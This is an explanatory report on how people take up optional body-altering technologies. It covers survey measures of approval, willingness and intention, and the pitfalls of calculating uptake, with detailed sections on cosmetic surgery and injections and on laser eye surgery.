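# How people take up optional radical technologies once they become available

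## What counts as taking up a technology, and how it is measured

An optional radical technology is a product or procedure that alters a person's body, mind, offspring or lifespan, and that people can realistically turn down. The term includes AI companions, the chatbots that some people treat as friends or partners, because they can alter close relationships. "Radical" is a matter of degree and changes over time, since several procedures that looked extreme when they appeared are now routine. Whether people can realistically refuse is a firmer test. Laser eye surgery is optional because a short-sighted person can keep wearing glasses, but a patient with a burst appendix has no realistic alternative to surgery. Uptake is the share of a stated population that has used the technology.

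This report draws on evidence from eight technologies: cosmetic surgery and injections, laser eye surgery, weight-loss drugs, cochlear implants (electronic devices that give deaf people a sense of sound), genetic tests for future disease, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) with embryo screening, cryonics (freezing people after legal death in the hope of reviving them), and AI chatbots. It uses these because the public has been able to get each one, there is some record of both how much each was used and what people said about it, and they range from commonplace to almost unused. A few are borderline cases under the definition. Cochlear implants and weight-loss drugs treat conditions that most doctors regard as medical, but a person can decline either without immediate danger.

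These eight are not a random sample of everything inventors have proposed, because they leave out options that no company ever sold, that governments banned or that failed early. The history of weight-loss medicine suggests how many such options there can be. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) identifies 25 medicines in regulators' records from 1950 to 2015 that were approved and later withdrawn in at least one country because they caused harm. The review excluded another 11 products that were never approved, as well as drugs that companies dropped for purely commercial reasons, so the full list of failures is longer.

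A sample of survivors leaves out some options that too few people wanted and others that people took to too readily. Abuse or dependence figured in 13 of the 25 drug withdrawals, so the sample does not necessarily exaggerate people's appetite for such things. Because of these omissions, the proportion of the eight that spread widely cannot be used to estimate the odds that a new technology will.

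### Approval, willingness and intention

When an option is new, surveys may be the only evidence of demand, and a "yes" can mean different things. Respondents express approval when they say it is acceptable for people to use the option. They express willingness when they say they would use it themselves if it were on offer, often under imagined conditions. They express intention when they say they plan to use an option that is already available.

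Answers to several different survey questions could be reported as "support for cryonics", and the level of support varies widely between them. In *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation*, Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021) asked respondents whether cryonics should be illegal, whether they would be interested in talking to a provider about signing up, and what they had decided to have done with their own bodies after death. Hardly anyone wanted a ban. A sizeable minority was open to talking to a provider, but only a small group had decided on cryonics, and most of that group had done nothing to arrange it.

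Research on PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis), medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it, clearly shows the difference between willingness and intention. In *Distinguishing hypothetical willingness from behavioral intentions to initiate HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP)*, Rendina, Whitfield and colleagues (2017) grouped 880 gay and bisexual men in the United States by their answers in 2015. About 43% were unwilling to take PrEP, 41% were willing but did not intend to, and 16% intended to. Measuring willingness alone would therefore have suggested that 57% would take PrEP, although only just over a quarter of that group intended to. A separate body of research examines how many people act on such intentions.

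Wording also affects the answers, even within one kind of question. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Perceptions of Women of Reproductive Age Regarding Fertility*, a survey of 612 women in the Al-Qassim region of Saudi Arabia, covered egg freezing without a medical reason. Some 58% thought the health ministry should make it accessible to all, which measures approval. Willingness to use it themselves varied with the stated reason. About 36% would consider it to guard against the decline of fertility with age, 19% for a career, and 16% simply to delay having a child.

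What a yes to a willingness question means can depend heavily on the conditions respondents are asked to imagine. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, studied a technique that ranks IVF embryos by their genetic chances of developing common diseases. After asking whether respondents approved of other people using it, they asked in two ways whether respondents would use it themselves. One version told respondents to suppose that they or their partner were already undergoing IVF. The other asked whether they would consider IVF specifically to get the screening. Saying yes to the first version means accepting an extra test, but saying yes to the second also means accepting a whole course of fertility treatment. Only the second is of much use to a forecaster interested in couples who can conceive without help.

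One weakness of approval as a measure is that many respondents are meeting the idea for the first time. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the evidence on the same technique, warns that high approval may reflect first impressions of the general idea and not a considered judgement. Stated willingness to use a technology may also reflect first impressions. In *Evaluation of Women's Awareness and Knowledge of Planned Oocyte Cryopreservation*, another egg-freezing survey, 451 of 915 women said they would consider the procedure at some point. Only 271 said they knew about it or had a history of it (their own or a partner's), so at least 180 of the women who said yes either had no information about the procedure or had never heard of it.

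That survey also found actual use of 1.3%, compared with the 49% who would consider it. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the women were answering about the rest of their lives, while the record of use covered only the years before the survey.

### From availability to use

Once an option is on sale, a person still has to hear of it, be eligible for it, be offered it, want it, afford it, go through with it and, if it requires more than one visit or dose, continue with it. The losses at each step compound. If four in five of the people who reached each of these seven steps passed it, only about one in five would complete them all, even though no single step would seem like a major obstacle.

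Health researchers have drawn up several versions of this sequence. In *Patient-centred access to health care*, Levesque, Harris and Russell (2013) describe five abilities: to perceive a need, to seek care, to reach it, to pay for it and to engage with it. Each ability has a counterpart in the service, so a patient may go without care because they do not recognise a need or because they have not heard of the clinic. The paper counts travel and lost income as costs, in addition to the price, and gives the example of casual workers who cannot leave work to see a doctor.

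The offer is a separate step because many of these options are available only through a professional. *What other choices might I have made?*, a study of men's decisions about PrEP, lists discussing the drug with a care provider and receiving a prescription as distinct steps that follow awareness and willingness. A doctor who declines to prescribe or never raises the subject can stop someone who wanted to continue.

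The people who are eligible for a technology are also not always the people who want it. Bullinger, Reyniers and colleagues (2019), in *Congruence between Hypothetical Willingness to Use Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis (PrEP) and Eligibility*, surveyed 1,444 men in Belgium who have sex with men. About 44% met the formal criteria for PrEP and about 70% were willing to use it, so at least a quarter of the sample were willing but ineligible. Measuring uptake as a share of everyone interested would make it look low because some of those people are ineligible, not because they are reluctant.

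Continued use is the step that uptake figures most often leave out. *PrEP use and willingness cascades among GBMSM in 15 Asian countries/territories*, a survey of gay, bisexual and other men who have sex with men, measured current use of PrEP separately from ever having taken it. People stop and restart as their circumstances change, and someone who quit after a week still counts as having taken it. The survey measured willingness only among men who had heard of PrEP but never taken it. That is sensible, but it can mislead anyone tracking willingness over time. The most willing men leave this group when they start taking PrEP, so willingness among the rest can fall while use is rising.

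A low uptake figure can arise at any of these steps, so it need not mean that people refused. In Brazil, for example, da Silva, Kanai and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Estimating the Bariatric Surgery Rate in the Potentially Eligible Population* that 738,430 adults in the 26 state capitals and the federal district were severely obese and had no private health insurance. Between 2017 and 2023 the public health system performed 8,205 weight-loss operations on this group, enough to reach 1.1% of it. The share was 17.5% in Curitiba and zero in four other capitals. Differences in taste between cities could hardly produce that pattern, and the study links it to the uneven supply of surgeons, hospitals and money. The study had no records of patients who declined, so it cannot show how many of the other 82% in Curitiba would have refused surgery.

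### Counting users

Most uptake figures should be calculated as a share of the eligible population, meaning the people who could use the option. Earlier Brazilian studies divided operations by all inhabitants and got rates between 2 and 5 per 100,000, which are low mostly because most people are not severely obese. Rates based on eligible people can also be hard to compare, because researchers define eligibility differently. *An Examination of Who Is Eligible and Who Is Receiving Bariatric Surgery* (Desogus, Menon and colleagues, 2023) is a correction to an earlier paper whose published rate was wrong by a factor of 100. It estimates that 0.17% of eligible people in England receive weight-loss surgery, compared with 1.24% in the United States and 0.54% in Canada. But the American figure counts adults with a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of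 40 or more, while the Canadian figure starts at 35. A lower threshold makes more people eligible, so the same number of operations gives a smaller percentage.

Measured uptake depends on the period covered as well as the population. Annual flow is the share of a population that uses an option in one year, and cumulative uptake is the share that has ever used it. Suppose a town has 1,000 eligible people, and each year 10 of them use an option for the first and only time. The annual flow is 1%. If nobody enters or leaves the eligible group, after 20 years 200 people will have used the option, so cumulative uptake will be 20%.

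Adding up annual flows gives cumulative uptake in this town only because every user is new. If the same 10 people came back each year, the annual flow would still be 1%, but cumulative uptake would stay at 1%. Most real options that wear off or need renewing fall between these two cases, and annual figures alone are not enough to tell where. It is also impossible to tell from an early cumulative figure where uptake will end up, since it usually climbs for years before it levels off.

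Real populations also change. If 25 more people in the invented town become eligible each year and nobody leaves, the eligible population reaches 1,500 after 20 years, and the 200 users make up 13.3% of it. Dividing by the original 1,000 would still give 20%, one and a half times the correct figure.

Tassicker, Teltscher and colleagues (2009), in *Problems assessing uptake of Huntington disease predictive testing and a proposed solution*, found this mistake in research on Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder that a genetic test can predict in healthy relatives of patients. Researchers had been dividing the running total of everybody ever tested by the number of people at risk at one moment. Yet each new diagnosis in a family can reveal more relatives at risk. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, used the corrected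 formula:

cumulative uptake (%) = T ÷ (P + N) × 100

Here T is the number of eligible people tested over the whole period, P is the number eligible at the start, and N is the number who become eligible during it. Nobody keeps a full list of the people in P and N, so researchers have to estimate both from the prevalence of the disease, and errors in those estimates affect the result.

Published figures often omit the period they cover. *The Economic Value of Reducing Adult Obesity in Greece* gives a rate for weight-loss surgery of about 0.4% of eligible people a year. *Bariatric Surgery and Incident Development of Obesity-Related Comorbidities* puts the share of eligible patients who receive the surgery at 0.5% to 1.0% but gives no period. Even careful papers mix annual and cumulative figures. Da Silva and colleagues compare their 1% for Brazil, which accumulated over seven years, with a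 rate of about 1% in the United States for 2015 alone, and conclude that rates are low everywhere. Spread evenly over the seven years, the Brazilian figure is about 0.16% a year, roughly a sixth of the American rate. It also excludes private surgery.

The numerator can also be too high, because clinics, manufacturers and professional bodies tend to count procedures rather than people. One patient may have two operations under the same anaesthetic, or the same operation on both eyes. Some treatments wear off and need repeating, and some operations need a second one to correct the first. A patient who changes clinics may appear in both clinics' records. If the clinic in the invented town recorded 30 procedures a year on its 10 patients, dividing procedures by eligible people would give an annual flow of 3%, three times the true figure.

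## Cosmetic surgery and injections

Cosmetic procedures change the appearance of a healthy body. Surgeons can remove fat (liposuction), enlarge breasts with implants or cut away loose skin around the eyes. Injections usually change less. Botulinum toxin, best known by the brand name Botox, relaxes the muscles that crease the skin, and fillers such as hyaluronic acid add volume to lips and cheeks. Almost all adults are eligible for at least one of these procedures.

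The International Society of Aesthetic Plastic Surgery (ISAPS), a professional body, estimates world totals from an annual survey of surgeons. According to its *New Global Aesthetics Report* (2025), plastic surgeons performed more than 17.4 million surgical procedures in 2024 and 20.5 million non-surgical ones, a category that includes injections, hair removal and chemical peels. ISAPS gave the increase since 2020 as 40% in its headline and 42.5% in the text. Part of that increase is recovery from the pandemic, when hospitals and clinics postponed much of their elective work in 2020.

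ISAPS's *Aesthetic procedures close to 35 million in 2023* (2024) reports a 40% rise over the previous four years, which compares 2023 with 2019, before the pandemic. This percentage does not fit with the society's figure for growth since 2020. Together they imply about 24.9 million procedures in 2019 and 26.6 million in 2020, an increase in the year when clinics closed. Growth was probably large, but these percentages are too rough to show how much of it was recovery from the pandemic.

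The total then fell to "over 35 million" in 2025 (ISAPS, *New Global Aesthetics Report*, 2026), some 5% to 8% below the year before. Eyelid surgery still grew, from about 2.1 million operations to 2,457,677, according to Diário do Centro do Mundo's *Lipo lidera cirurgias plásticas no Brasil; pálpebras ficam no topo mundial* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the same survey. Liposuction fell from more than 2.2 million operations in 2023 to 1,849,828.

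The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Annual Plastic Surgery Statistics* lists 1,523,330 cosmetic operations in the United States for 2025. These included 317,196 liposuctions, about the same number as in 2024. Even if every operation had been on a different person, only about 0.6% of the country's roughly 270 million adults would have had one that year.

### What the totals count

Only 2,975 surgeons answered the ISAPS survey for 2024, 700 of them in the United States, according to AmSpa's *ISAPS Releases 2024 Global Survey Results, Ranks Surgical and Nonsurgical Procedure Popularity* (2025). ISAPS used their answers to estimate that plastic surgeons as a whole performed 37.9 million procedures. In simplified form, if the surgeons who reply from one country average 300 procedures a year and the country has 1,000 plastic surgeons, the estimate for that country is 300,000.

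That works only if the surgeons who reply resemble the ones who do not. Participation is voluntary, and ISAPS's *Global Statistics* page offered a monthly prize draw to members who answered. On its blog, ISAPS urged surgeons to share their data so that their country would gain "the recognition it deserves". A surgeon with a busy cosmetic practice has more reason to respond to that appeal than one who mostly repairs injuries. If busy surgeons do reply more often, the estimates are too high. The mix of respondents also changes. ISAPS had a record number of participants for 2024, including many from new regions, so some of the change in the totals may come from the change in respondents.

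ISAPS also changes which procedures it asks about. It added several to its survey for 2024, including scar revision, which ranked just ahead of nose reshaping at about 1 million operations. Scar revision alone accounts for around 1 million of the 1.6 million increase in surgery between 2023 and 2024. ISAPS also reported that breast surgery fell by 14.1% and body surgery by 14.8%, so the added procedures probably produced much of the 10% rise in surgery overall.

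*Interest in Aesthetic Health Remained Consistent Despite Economic Uncertainty in 2024*, from the American Society of Plastic Surgeons (ASPS), reported nearly 1.6 million cosmetic operations for 2024, including 306,196 breast augmentations. A year later, the society revised those figures to 1,425,390 and 273,302. Cosmetic surgery grew by 7% in 2025 and breast augmentation by 11% compared with the revised figures, but both fell compared with the original ones.

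The ISAPS survey has a larger gap because it covers only plastic surgeons, while dermatologists, nurses and others also give injections. For the United States in 2024, ISAPS estimated 1,794,384 botulinum toxin procedures, while ASPS estimated 9,883,711 injections of this type, more than five times as many. Different survey methods may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from injections by other practitioners. ASPS has since stopped publishing counts for injections while it looks for a better data source.

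Much of Brazil's market for aesthetic procedures is outside medicine. About 6 million Brazilians have had procedures from practitioners who are not doctors, according to *6 milhões de brasileiros já fizeram procedimentos estéticos com não médicos* (Luisa, 2026). ISAPS's figures for 2024 imply that plastic surgeons in Brazil performed about 800,000 non-surgical procedures that year. A lifetime count of people is not comparable with a year's count of procedures, but a survey of plastic surgeons plainly misses many users.

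The survey misses some users and counts others several times. If the average botulinum toxin patient came three times in 2024, the 7.8 million procedures that ISAPS recorded would represent 2.6 million people. ASPS's figure for breast augmentation also includes revisions of earlier implants.

The annual totals also count people who change their minds, because having implants removed is recorded as another procedure. ISAPS's long-run review, *Trends in Surgical and Nonsurgical Aesthetic Procedures* (2024), found that implant removal had grown faster than any other procedure since 2015, rising 46.3% in five years.

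### Use and disapproval

In Pew Research Center's 2016 survey *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities*, 4% of American adults said they had ever had elective cosmetic surgery, and 2% said they had ever had skin or lip injections. These figures count people directly and include work by any practitioner. Some respondents may not have admitted to a procedure, which would make the true shares higher.

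Far more people approved of cosmetic procedures than had undergone one. About 62% called cosmetic surgery an appropriate use of technology, while 34% said it took technology too far. For fillers and similar injections, 53% called them appropriate. Yet 61% said that people are too quick to have cosmetic procedures for unimportant reasons. If the same people answered both questions, at least 23% of Americans held this view while also considering cosmetic surgery appropriate. They presumably accepted that surgery should be available but disliked how others used it.

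The 61% may overstate the disapproval, because Pew made respondents choose between two statements. The other statement, chosen by 36%, was that cosmetic procedures are understandable in a competitive world where attractive people have an advantage. Neither statement suited someone who had no objection to cosmetic surgery but doubted that looks bring much advantage. When another question offered a middle option, 54% said that cosmetic surgery brings society both benefits and downsides, while 26% saw more downsides and 16% saw more benefits.

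Among people who had had cosmetic surgery, 85% called it appropriate, compared with 58% of those who had not had it and had no close friend or relative who had. Having surgery may improve people's opinion of it, but people who already approve are also more likely to have it, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects. Approval was also higher among people with family incomes of $75,000 or more (78%) than among those with incomes below $30,000 (49%), who may have been judging something they could not afford.

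Use was growing before and after Pew's survey. ISAPS's review put body and limb operations worldwide at 2.6 million in 2009 and more than 5.1 million in 2023. Pew found disapproval among Americans, so its results can't be directly compared with these worldwide figures, and one poll can't show whether attitudes softened as use increased. Samuel Lin, a Boston surgeon quoted in the ASPS report, sees more acceptance of procedures that improve quality of life, but he is describing the people who come to surgeons.

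Widespread disapproval need not hold back growth when so few people are users. Uptake of surgery could have doubled from 4% to 8% without any critic changing their mind, because the 62% who approved were more than enough to supply the new patients. A forecaster would have been wrong to read the 61% as a sign of weak demand, or the 62% as the share of people who wanted surgery for themselves.

### From surgery to injections

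Injections seem to be an easier way to start cosmetic treatment than surgery. One session costs less than an operation and needs little recovery time. Botulinum toxin wears off by itself, and a doctor can dissolve hyaluronic acid filler with an enzyme. A hesitant person can try a small change, see how it looks and let it fade. These differences may explain why people moved from surgery to injections.

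U.S. procedure counts fit that explanation. ASPS estimated over 28.5 million minimally invasive treatments in 2024, about 18 for every cosmetic operation. ASPS's *Lift Procedures Led Growth as Demand for Restoration Drove Plastic Surgery* reports that roughly 80% of such treatments in 2025 were botulinum toxin or similar injections and fillers. But repeat visits inflate the ratio, and when Pew counted people instead of procedures, it found that twice as many Americans had had surgery as injections by 2016. Surgery had been available for much longer, so people had had more time to get it. Many people may also have started injections since 2016.

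Pew's approval figures fit the explanation less well. If people objected mainly to the size and permanence of surgery, more should have approved of fillers than of operations, but approval of fillers was nine percentage points lower. Ease of reversal may still make a person more willing to try an injection, but it evidently did not make injections more acceptable to the public.

Recent figures show little sign that the move away from surgery is continuing, at least among plastic surgeons. *ISAPS Reports a Rise in Aesthetic Surgery Worldwide* (Kerrigan-Lowe, 2023) gives totals of 14.9 million surgical and 18.8 million non-surgical procedures for 2022. The following year, by ISAPS's calculation, surgery grew by 5.5% and non-surgical work by less than 2%. Over the two years to 2024, surgery rose by 17% and non-surgical work by 9%, but without about 1 million scar revisions, surgery rose by only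 around 10%. *Maturidade* (Santos, 2026), a column in a Brazilian regional newspaper, reports that the ISAPS figures for 2025 show a fall in injectables.

British surgeons recorded a much steeper drop. An audit by the British Association of Aesthetic Plastic Surgeons (BAAPS, 2026) found that its members' botulinum toxin and filler treatments fell 20%, from 9,807 in 2024 to 7,834 in 2025, while their cosmetic operations fell only 2%, to 26,840. Patients may have gone to nurses or high-street clinics instead, and an audit of surgeons would not include those treatments. The figures are therefore weak evidence that people wanted fewer injections, though they show that surgery was not losing share to injections in surgeons' own practices.

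Surgery may also be cheaper in the long run. A surgeon quoted in BAAPS's *BBLs and Baywatch Boobs Out* argued that patients increasingly want lasting results, which compare well with paying for injections several times a year. Kelly Killeen, a surgeon in Beverly Hills quoted by ASPS, likewise said that patients were moving away from fillers. Both earn money from operations, but some of the American figures are consistent with their claims. Facelifts rose by 13% in 2025, and operations that move a patient's own fat into the face rose by 39%.

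Weight-loss drugs have led some people to consider cosmetic surgery, because rapid weight loss can leave loose skin and a hollow face that injections do not fully correct. In the ASPS survey, 82% of surgeons had received consultation requests related to the drugs. Surgeons reported more of these consultations about tummy tucks than about any other body procedure, yet the number of tummy tucks rose by only 2%. ASPS suggests that many patients were still weighing the cost, timing and recovery of surgery.

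Injections are cheaper than surgery, less invasive and reversible, which helps explain why they make up so many cosmetic procedures. These advantages don't reliably predict which way the market will move next, because injections are as easy to stop as to start, and the price of repeating them gives some users a reason to choose an operation.

### Social pressure

Some evidence supports the common view that other people's expectations drive the growth of cosmetic procedures. Brazilians who chose practitioners who were not doctors said recommendations from friends and family were among their main reasons, along with lower prices. In a Pew survey, 36% of Americans agreed that cosmetic procedures are understandable and that looks bring a competitive advantage. If they are right, each person who has a procedure may put a little more pressure on others to do the same.

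Surgeons also describe patients copying what they see online. Steven Pearlman, a New York surgeon interviewed by Rostamian (2026) in *Why Plastic Surgeons Say Patients Have Moved On From “Instagram Face”*, said that patients used to bring photos of celebrities and influencers, but many now bring pictures of themselves edited with beauty apps. BAAPS's surgeon said that celebrities who talk openly about their facelifts have shown the public what surgery can do. These surgeons see only people who seek treatment, so we can't tell from their anecdotes how many patients would have come anyway.

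Social media alone does not easily explain the age pattern. ASPS found that nearly every common operation, including liposuction and breast augmentation, declined in 2025 in the age group just below the 26-to-35 group. Demaree (2026) reported in *Baby Boomers Are Flocking to This Plastic Surgery Procedure* that procedures among people aged 66 and over rose by 24%, the largest increase of any age group. If online images were the main cause, growth should have been greatest among the young. Older people tend to have more savings, which could explain some of the difference, and one year's change is not enough to establish a trend.

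ASPS offers a different explanation. In its survey, 75% of surgeons named restoration after pregnancy, ageing or weight loss as a leading reason for surgery, and ASPS concluded that the data do not support vanity as the main motive. But the survey asked surgeons rather than patients, and surgeons have an interest in a flattering answer. Two-thirds of them also named aesthetic enhancement. Social pressure may also play a part in wanting to look younger, since a person may want this because others treat older people worse.

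Social pressure can also reduce use. Rostamian links the decline of the heavily filled "Instagram Face" partly to celebrities who had their filler dissolved. Publicity can make a look embarrassing after helping to spread it, and people whose treatment wears off can follow the new fashion by not repeating it.

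## Laser eye surgery

Laser eye surgery corrects short sight, long sight and astigmatism by reshaping the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. In LASIK, the most common version, a surgeon cuts a thin flap in the cornea, folds it back, uses a laser to remove a little of the tissue underneath, and puts the flap back. Two related operations, PRK and SMILE, reshape the cornea without a flap, and American totals for laser eye surgery usually combine all three.

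The head of one professional body told Extrapolations' *Refractive Surgery*, a collection of technology forecasts, that the profession had hoped LASIK would become as expected as braces on teeth, but that this "did not happen". Yet the operation looks easy to sell. Joffe (2021), in *The 25th Anniversary of Laser Vision Correction in the United States*, writes that patients can be in and out in under two hours and have 20/20 vision, the usual standard for normal sight, within a day. Unlike a Botox injection, the correction is meant to last, although most people will still need reading glasses from their forties as their eyes age.

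### Growth, plateau and decline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first two lasers in 1995 and 1996. In a 2013 forecast excerpted by Extrapolations, Guy Kezirian, an eye surgeon and industry consultant, and colleagues estimated that procedures peaked at about 1.5 million in 2000. In 2001 surgeons were performing about 1.4 million a year, and most people in the field still projected growth, according to Healio's *Refractive corneal surgery poised for strong comeback in 2021* (2021).

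Accounts of the next few years differ. Kezirian and colleagues describe a fall from late 2001 and a slight rebound between 2003 and 2007. NVISION's *How Many People Get LASIK Each Year?*, a clinic chain's page that draws on Joffe, reports a steady volume of about 1.4 million a year until 2007. Both show a sharp fall around 2008 and no recovery. The Healio column gives just over 500,000 procedures for 2010, Kezirian and colleagues give about 700,000 for 2012, and Joffe puts the whole decade below 800,000 a year. Patients pay for the surgery themselves, so there are no insurance claims to count, and the older figures are estimates.

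Better data exist from 2015, when the Refractive Surgery Council, an industry group, began collecting procedure totals from the companies that make the lasers. *Laser Vision Correction Recovers* (Larkin, 2022) reported that the council's count reached 833,000 in 2021, the highest in the series. The council recorded 200,672 procedures in the first three months of 2022 (*RSC Reports More Than 200,000 LVC Procedures Performed in Q1 2022*). A surgeon quoted in Healio's *Consistent positive trends in refractive surgery revamp motivation to innovation* (2022) said volume had stayed fairly stable since.

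The number of eyes treated each year has dropped steeply since then. STAAR Surgical's *FDA Expands U.S. Age Indication for EVO ICL* (2026), citing the council's data to the end of 2024, reported a fall of nearly 40% in three years, to the lowest level in decades. By September 2026 the company was reporting a 52% fall since 2022, according to Eyewire News. If the 2022 total was about 800,000, surgeons now treat a little under 400,000 eyes a year. STAAR has a reason to publicise the decline because it makes lenses that surgeons implant in the eye as an alternative to laser correction, but surgeons who perform LASIK also report a decline.

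### From eyes to people

All these totals count eyes, and most patients have both treated. Halving the totals gives about 750,000 patients in 2000, just over 400,000 in 2021 and just under 200,000 now. It is easy to mistake procedures for patients. BIDMC's *Managing Expectations*, from a Boston hospital, says that about 600,000 people have the surgery each year, whereas CRST Europe's *Top 10 Ways to Grow Your LASIK Volume* gives the same number for procedures.

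Kezirian and colleagues estimated how many Americans were candidates for surgery:

310 million people × 36.5% aged 18 to 45 × 50% with a treatable eye condition × 50% with enough disposable income = 28.3 million

The paper reports annual penetration, its term for the share of candidates treated in a year, as 2.7% at the peak and 1.2% in the later, quieter market. It defines this as procedures divided by candidates, but that would give 5.3% and 2.5%. Its percentages are correct only if the number of procedures is first halved to get the number of people treated, assuming two each.

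Joffe's figure of 0.2% is an annual rate, but NVISION repeats it as the total share of people with poor sight who use laser surgery. The number of patients is about the same as in Kezirian's estimate for the quieter market. Joffe's percentage is lower because its denominator appears to be roughly 200 million people, nearly everyone in the country whose sight needs correcting. Many of them are too old for LASIK or have eyes that are unsuitable for it. The table shows how the percentage changes with the denominator for the same 350,000 patients.

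| Who counts as a possible patient | Number of people | Share treated in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 45, treatable and able to afford it (Kezirian and colleagues) | 28.3 million | 1.2% |
| The same group without the income test | 56.6 million | 0.6% |
| Joffe's pool of potential patients | 50 million | 0.7% |
| Everyone whose sight needs correcting | about 200 million | 0.2% |

The income test is useful to a company that wants to know how many customers it could win now. It is less useful for explaining low uptake, because it excludes people who can't afford the surgery. If LASIK became more expensive, the number of candidates would fall along with the number of patients, and penetration might hardly change.

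Joffe's figure of 20 to 25 million eyes treated in the first 25 years amounts to 10 to 12.5 million people, if each had both eyes treated once. If candidates enter the pool of 50 million at 18 and leave at 45, about 96 million people were in it at some point during those years, which puts cumulative uptake at roughly 10% to 13%. Dividing by 50 million instead would give 20% to 25%, but would repeat the mistake in the Huntington's research. The rough estimate suggests that uptake of laser surgery levelled off at a sizeable minority of candidates.

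### Satisfied patients and everyone else

Most patients are pleased with the result. *Quality of Life After Laser Vision Correction* cites a meta-analysis in which 95.4% of LASIK patients were satisfied with the sharpness of their sight. Harvard Medical School's *Raising Awareness* gives an average satisfaction rate of 95% before 2008 and 98.7% with modern lasers.

The most informative evidence on side effects comes from the two PROWL studies (Patient-Reported Outcomes with LASIK), which the FDA ran with the National Eye Institute and the Department of Defense. Eydelman and colleagues published the results in 2017. One study followed 262 active-duty military personnel at a Navy centre for six months, and the other 312 civilians at five clinics for three months. Participants in both completed detailed questionnaires before and after surgery, and they were more than twice as likely to report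 a visual symptom on the questionnaire as to mention it to their doctor.

Only 1% to 4% of participants were dissatisfied with their vision afterwards. Yet among those who had no visual symptoms beforehand, 43% in the military study and 46% in the civilian one had at least one new symptom, such as halos or glare around lights, after three months. About 28% of those who started without dry-eye symptoms had developed them. Fewer than 1% of participants said visual symptoms made their usual activities very difficult or impossible. Visual symptoms became less common overall, since many people had been bothered by them while wearing glasses or contact lenses. A patient can evidently notice a new side effect and still be glad to have had the operation, but the studies were too small and too short to reveal much about rare or long-lasting harm.

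Satisfaction rates cover only people who wanted surgery, could pay for it and passed a medical examination. A surgeon quoted in *A decline in LASIK procedures* (Stodola, 2024) said that only 70% to 75% of the people who came to the clinic used to qualify for LASIK. According to Harvard's figures, satisfaction rose after 2008, but demand did not rise with it, and the number of procedures stayed well below its earlier level.

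In surveys of the wider public, far more people want to be free of glasses and contact lenses than are open to laser surgery. STAAR questioned 7,800 consumers in Asia, Europe and the United States between March 2025 and May 2026. Eyewire News reports that 80% wanted to be free of glasses and contact lenses but 59% were not open to laser correction, so at least 39% wanted the result but were not open to the operation. In Spain, 88% wanted to give up glasses and contact lenses, but fewer than 24% were considering laser surgery, according to Europa Press' *Casi el 90% de los españoles quiere dejar las gafas* (2026).

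STAAR sells the rival product, removable lenses, which are the kind of reversible option that 58% found attractive. The 59% figure therefore needs independent confirmation. Even if it is accurate, up to 41% were open to having laser surgery at some point in life, which commits them to very little. That share is many times the share of candidates who have the surgery in any year.

### Price and recessions

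Joffe puts the price at $2,000 per eye, give or take $1,000, so a typical patient pays about $4,000 for both eyes. That is a lot to pay at once, though the surgeon Gregory Parkhurst writes in CRST Europe that he tells patients LASIK pays for itself in about three and a half years through savings on glasses and contact lenses.

Discounts have not revealed much untapped demand. In the early years, several companies opened chains of cheap LASIK centres. CRST (2005), a trade magazine for eye surgeons, estimated that 15% of candidates considered price alone, and reported that volume stopped growing once the chains had treated them. The estimate comes from within the trade, but this plateau is what one would expect if most of the other candidates had another reason to stay away.

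Recessions have a clearer effect. Lachman reported in *Difficult Days for Laser Vision Correction Market and AMO* that laser correction fell in 2008 along with other large optional purchases, while cataract surgery, which patients find harder to put off, seemed unaffected. However, *Trends in refractive surgery at an academic center* points out that the FDA held a widely reported hearing in April 2008 for patients unhappy with their LASIK results, so money and fear may both have kept people away.

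A recession also doesn't easily explain why patients stayed away after it ended. In CRST's *Cash-Strapped Millennials Make Do with Contact Lenses in Lieu of LASIK*, one surgeon reported 20 to 30 operations a month, compared with 100 to 120 in the boom years. Part of the boom may have come from a backlog of people who had disliked their glasses for decades and could all have surgery within a few years of the lasers' arrival. After that, clinics depended more on young adults becoming old enough for surgery.

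Surgeons have again blamed money for the latest decline. One told Stodola that patients under 40 were short of cash and that the drop was probably temporary, but volume kept falling. Others said that many patients were choosing lens operations instead. STAAR's lenses can account for only a small part of the fall. STAAR Surgical (2026) reported US sales of a little over $6 million a quarter, while laser surgeons are treating about 100,000 fewer eyes a quarter than in 2022. If the lenses had replaced all the lost laser procedures, they would have sold for less than $70 each. Refractive lens exchange, in which a surgeon replaces the eye's own lens, may account for more, but it mainly suits people who are middle-aged or older.

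### Fear, and glasses that work

In STAAR's survey, 38% of respondents named safety as a barrier to laser correction, 38% named fear of the procedure, and 32% named cost. Joffe also lists fear and cost as the main obstacles and says they have not changed. PROWL's findings on new symptoms give the fear some basis, and someone who already sees well with glasses has a lot to lose.

From the early 2000s surgeons could cut the LASIK flap with a second laser instead of a blade. Parkhurst writes that one might have expected a large rise in procedures, but it never came. Parkhurst blames clinics for frightening people away from LASIK altogether by advertising the new laser with warnings about their competitors' "razor blades".

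Eye surgeons themselves are much keener. *Prevalence of laser vision correction in ophthalmologists who perform refractive surgery* (2015) describes a questionnaire sent to 250 of them, chosen at random. Of the 107 respondents who were suitable for laser correction, 67 (63%) had had it. CRST puts that at more than four times the rate in the general population, which implies a general rate of less than 16%, close to the rough estimate above. Surgeons understand the risks and can choose a colleague they trust, but they may also get a discount, and those who had had the surgery may have been more likely to answer. Still, 40 of the 107 had kept their glasses or contact lenses despite their expert knowledge of the surgery.

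The pandemic is the best test of whether ordinary glasses hold back demand for surgery, because masks suddenly made glasses worse. Masks fogged the lenses and sent breath over the eyes, drying them and making contact lenses uncomfortable. Procedures rose 16.3% in the last quarter of 2020 compared with a year earlier, according to the Refractive Surgery Council's *Demand for Laser Vision Correction Procedures Increases During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). A Dublin surgeon who routinely asked patients why they had come told Larkin that at least half mentioned problems with their glasses.

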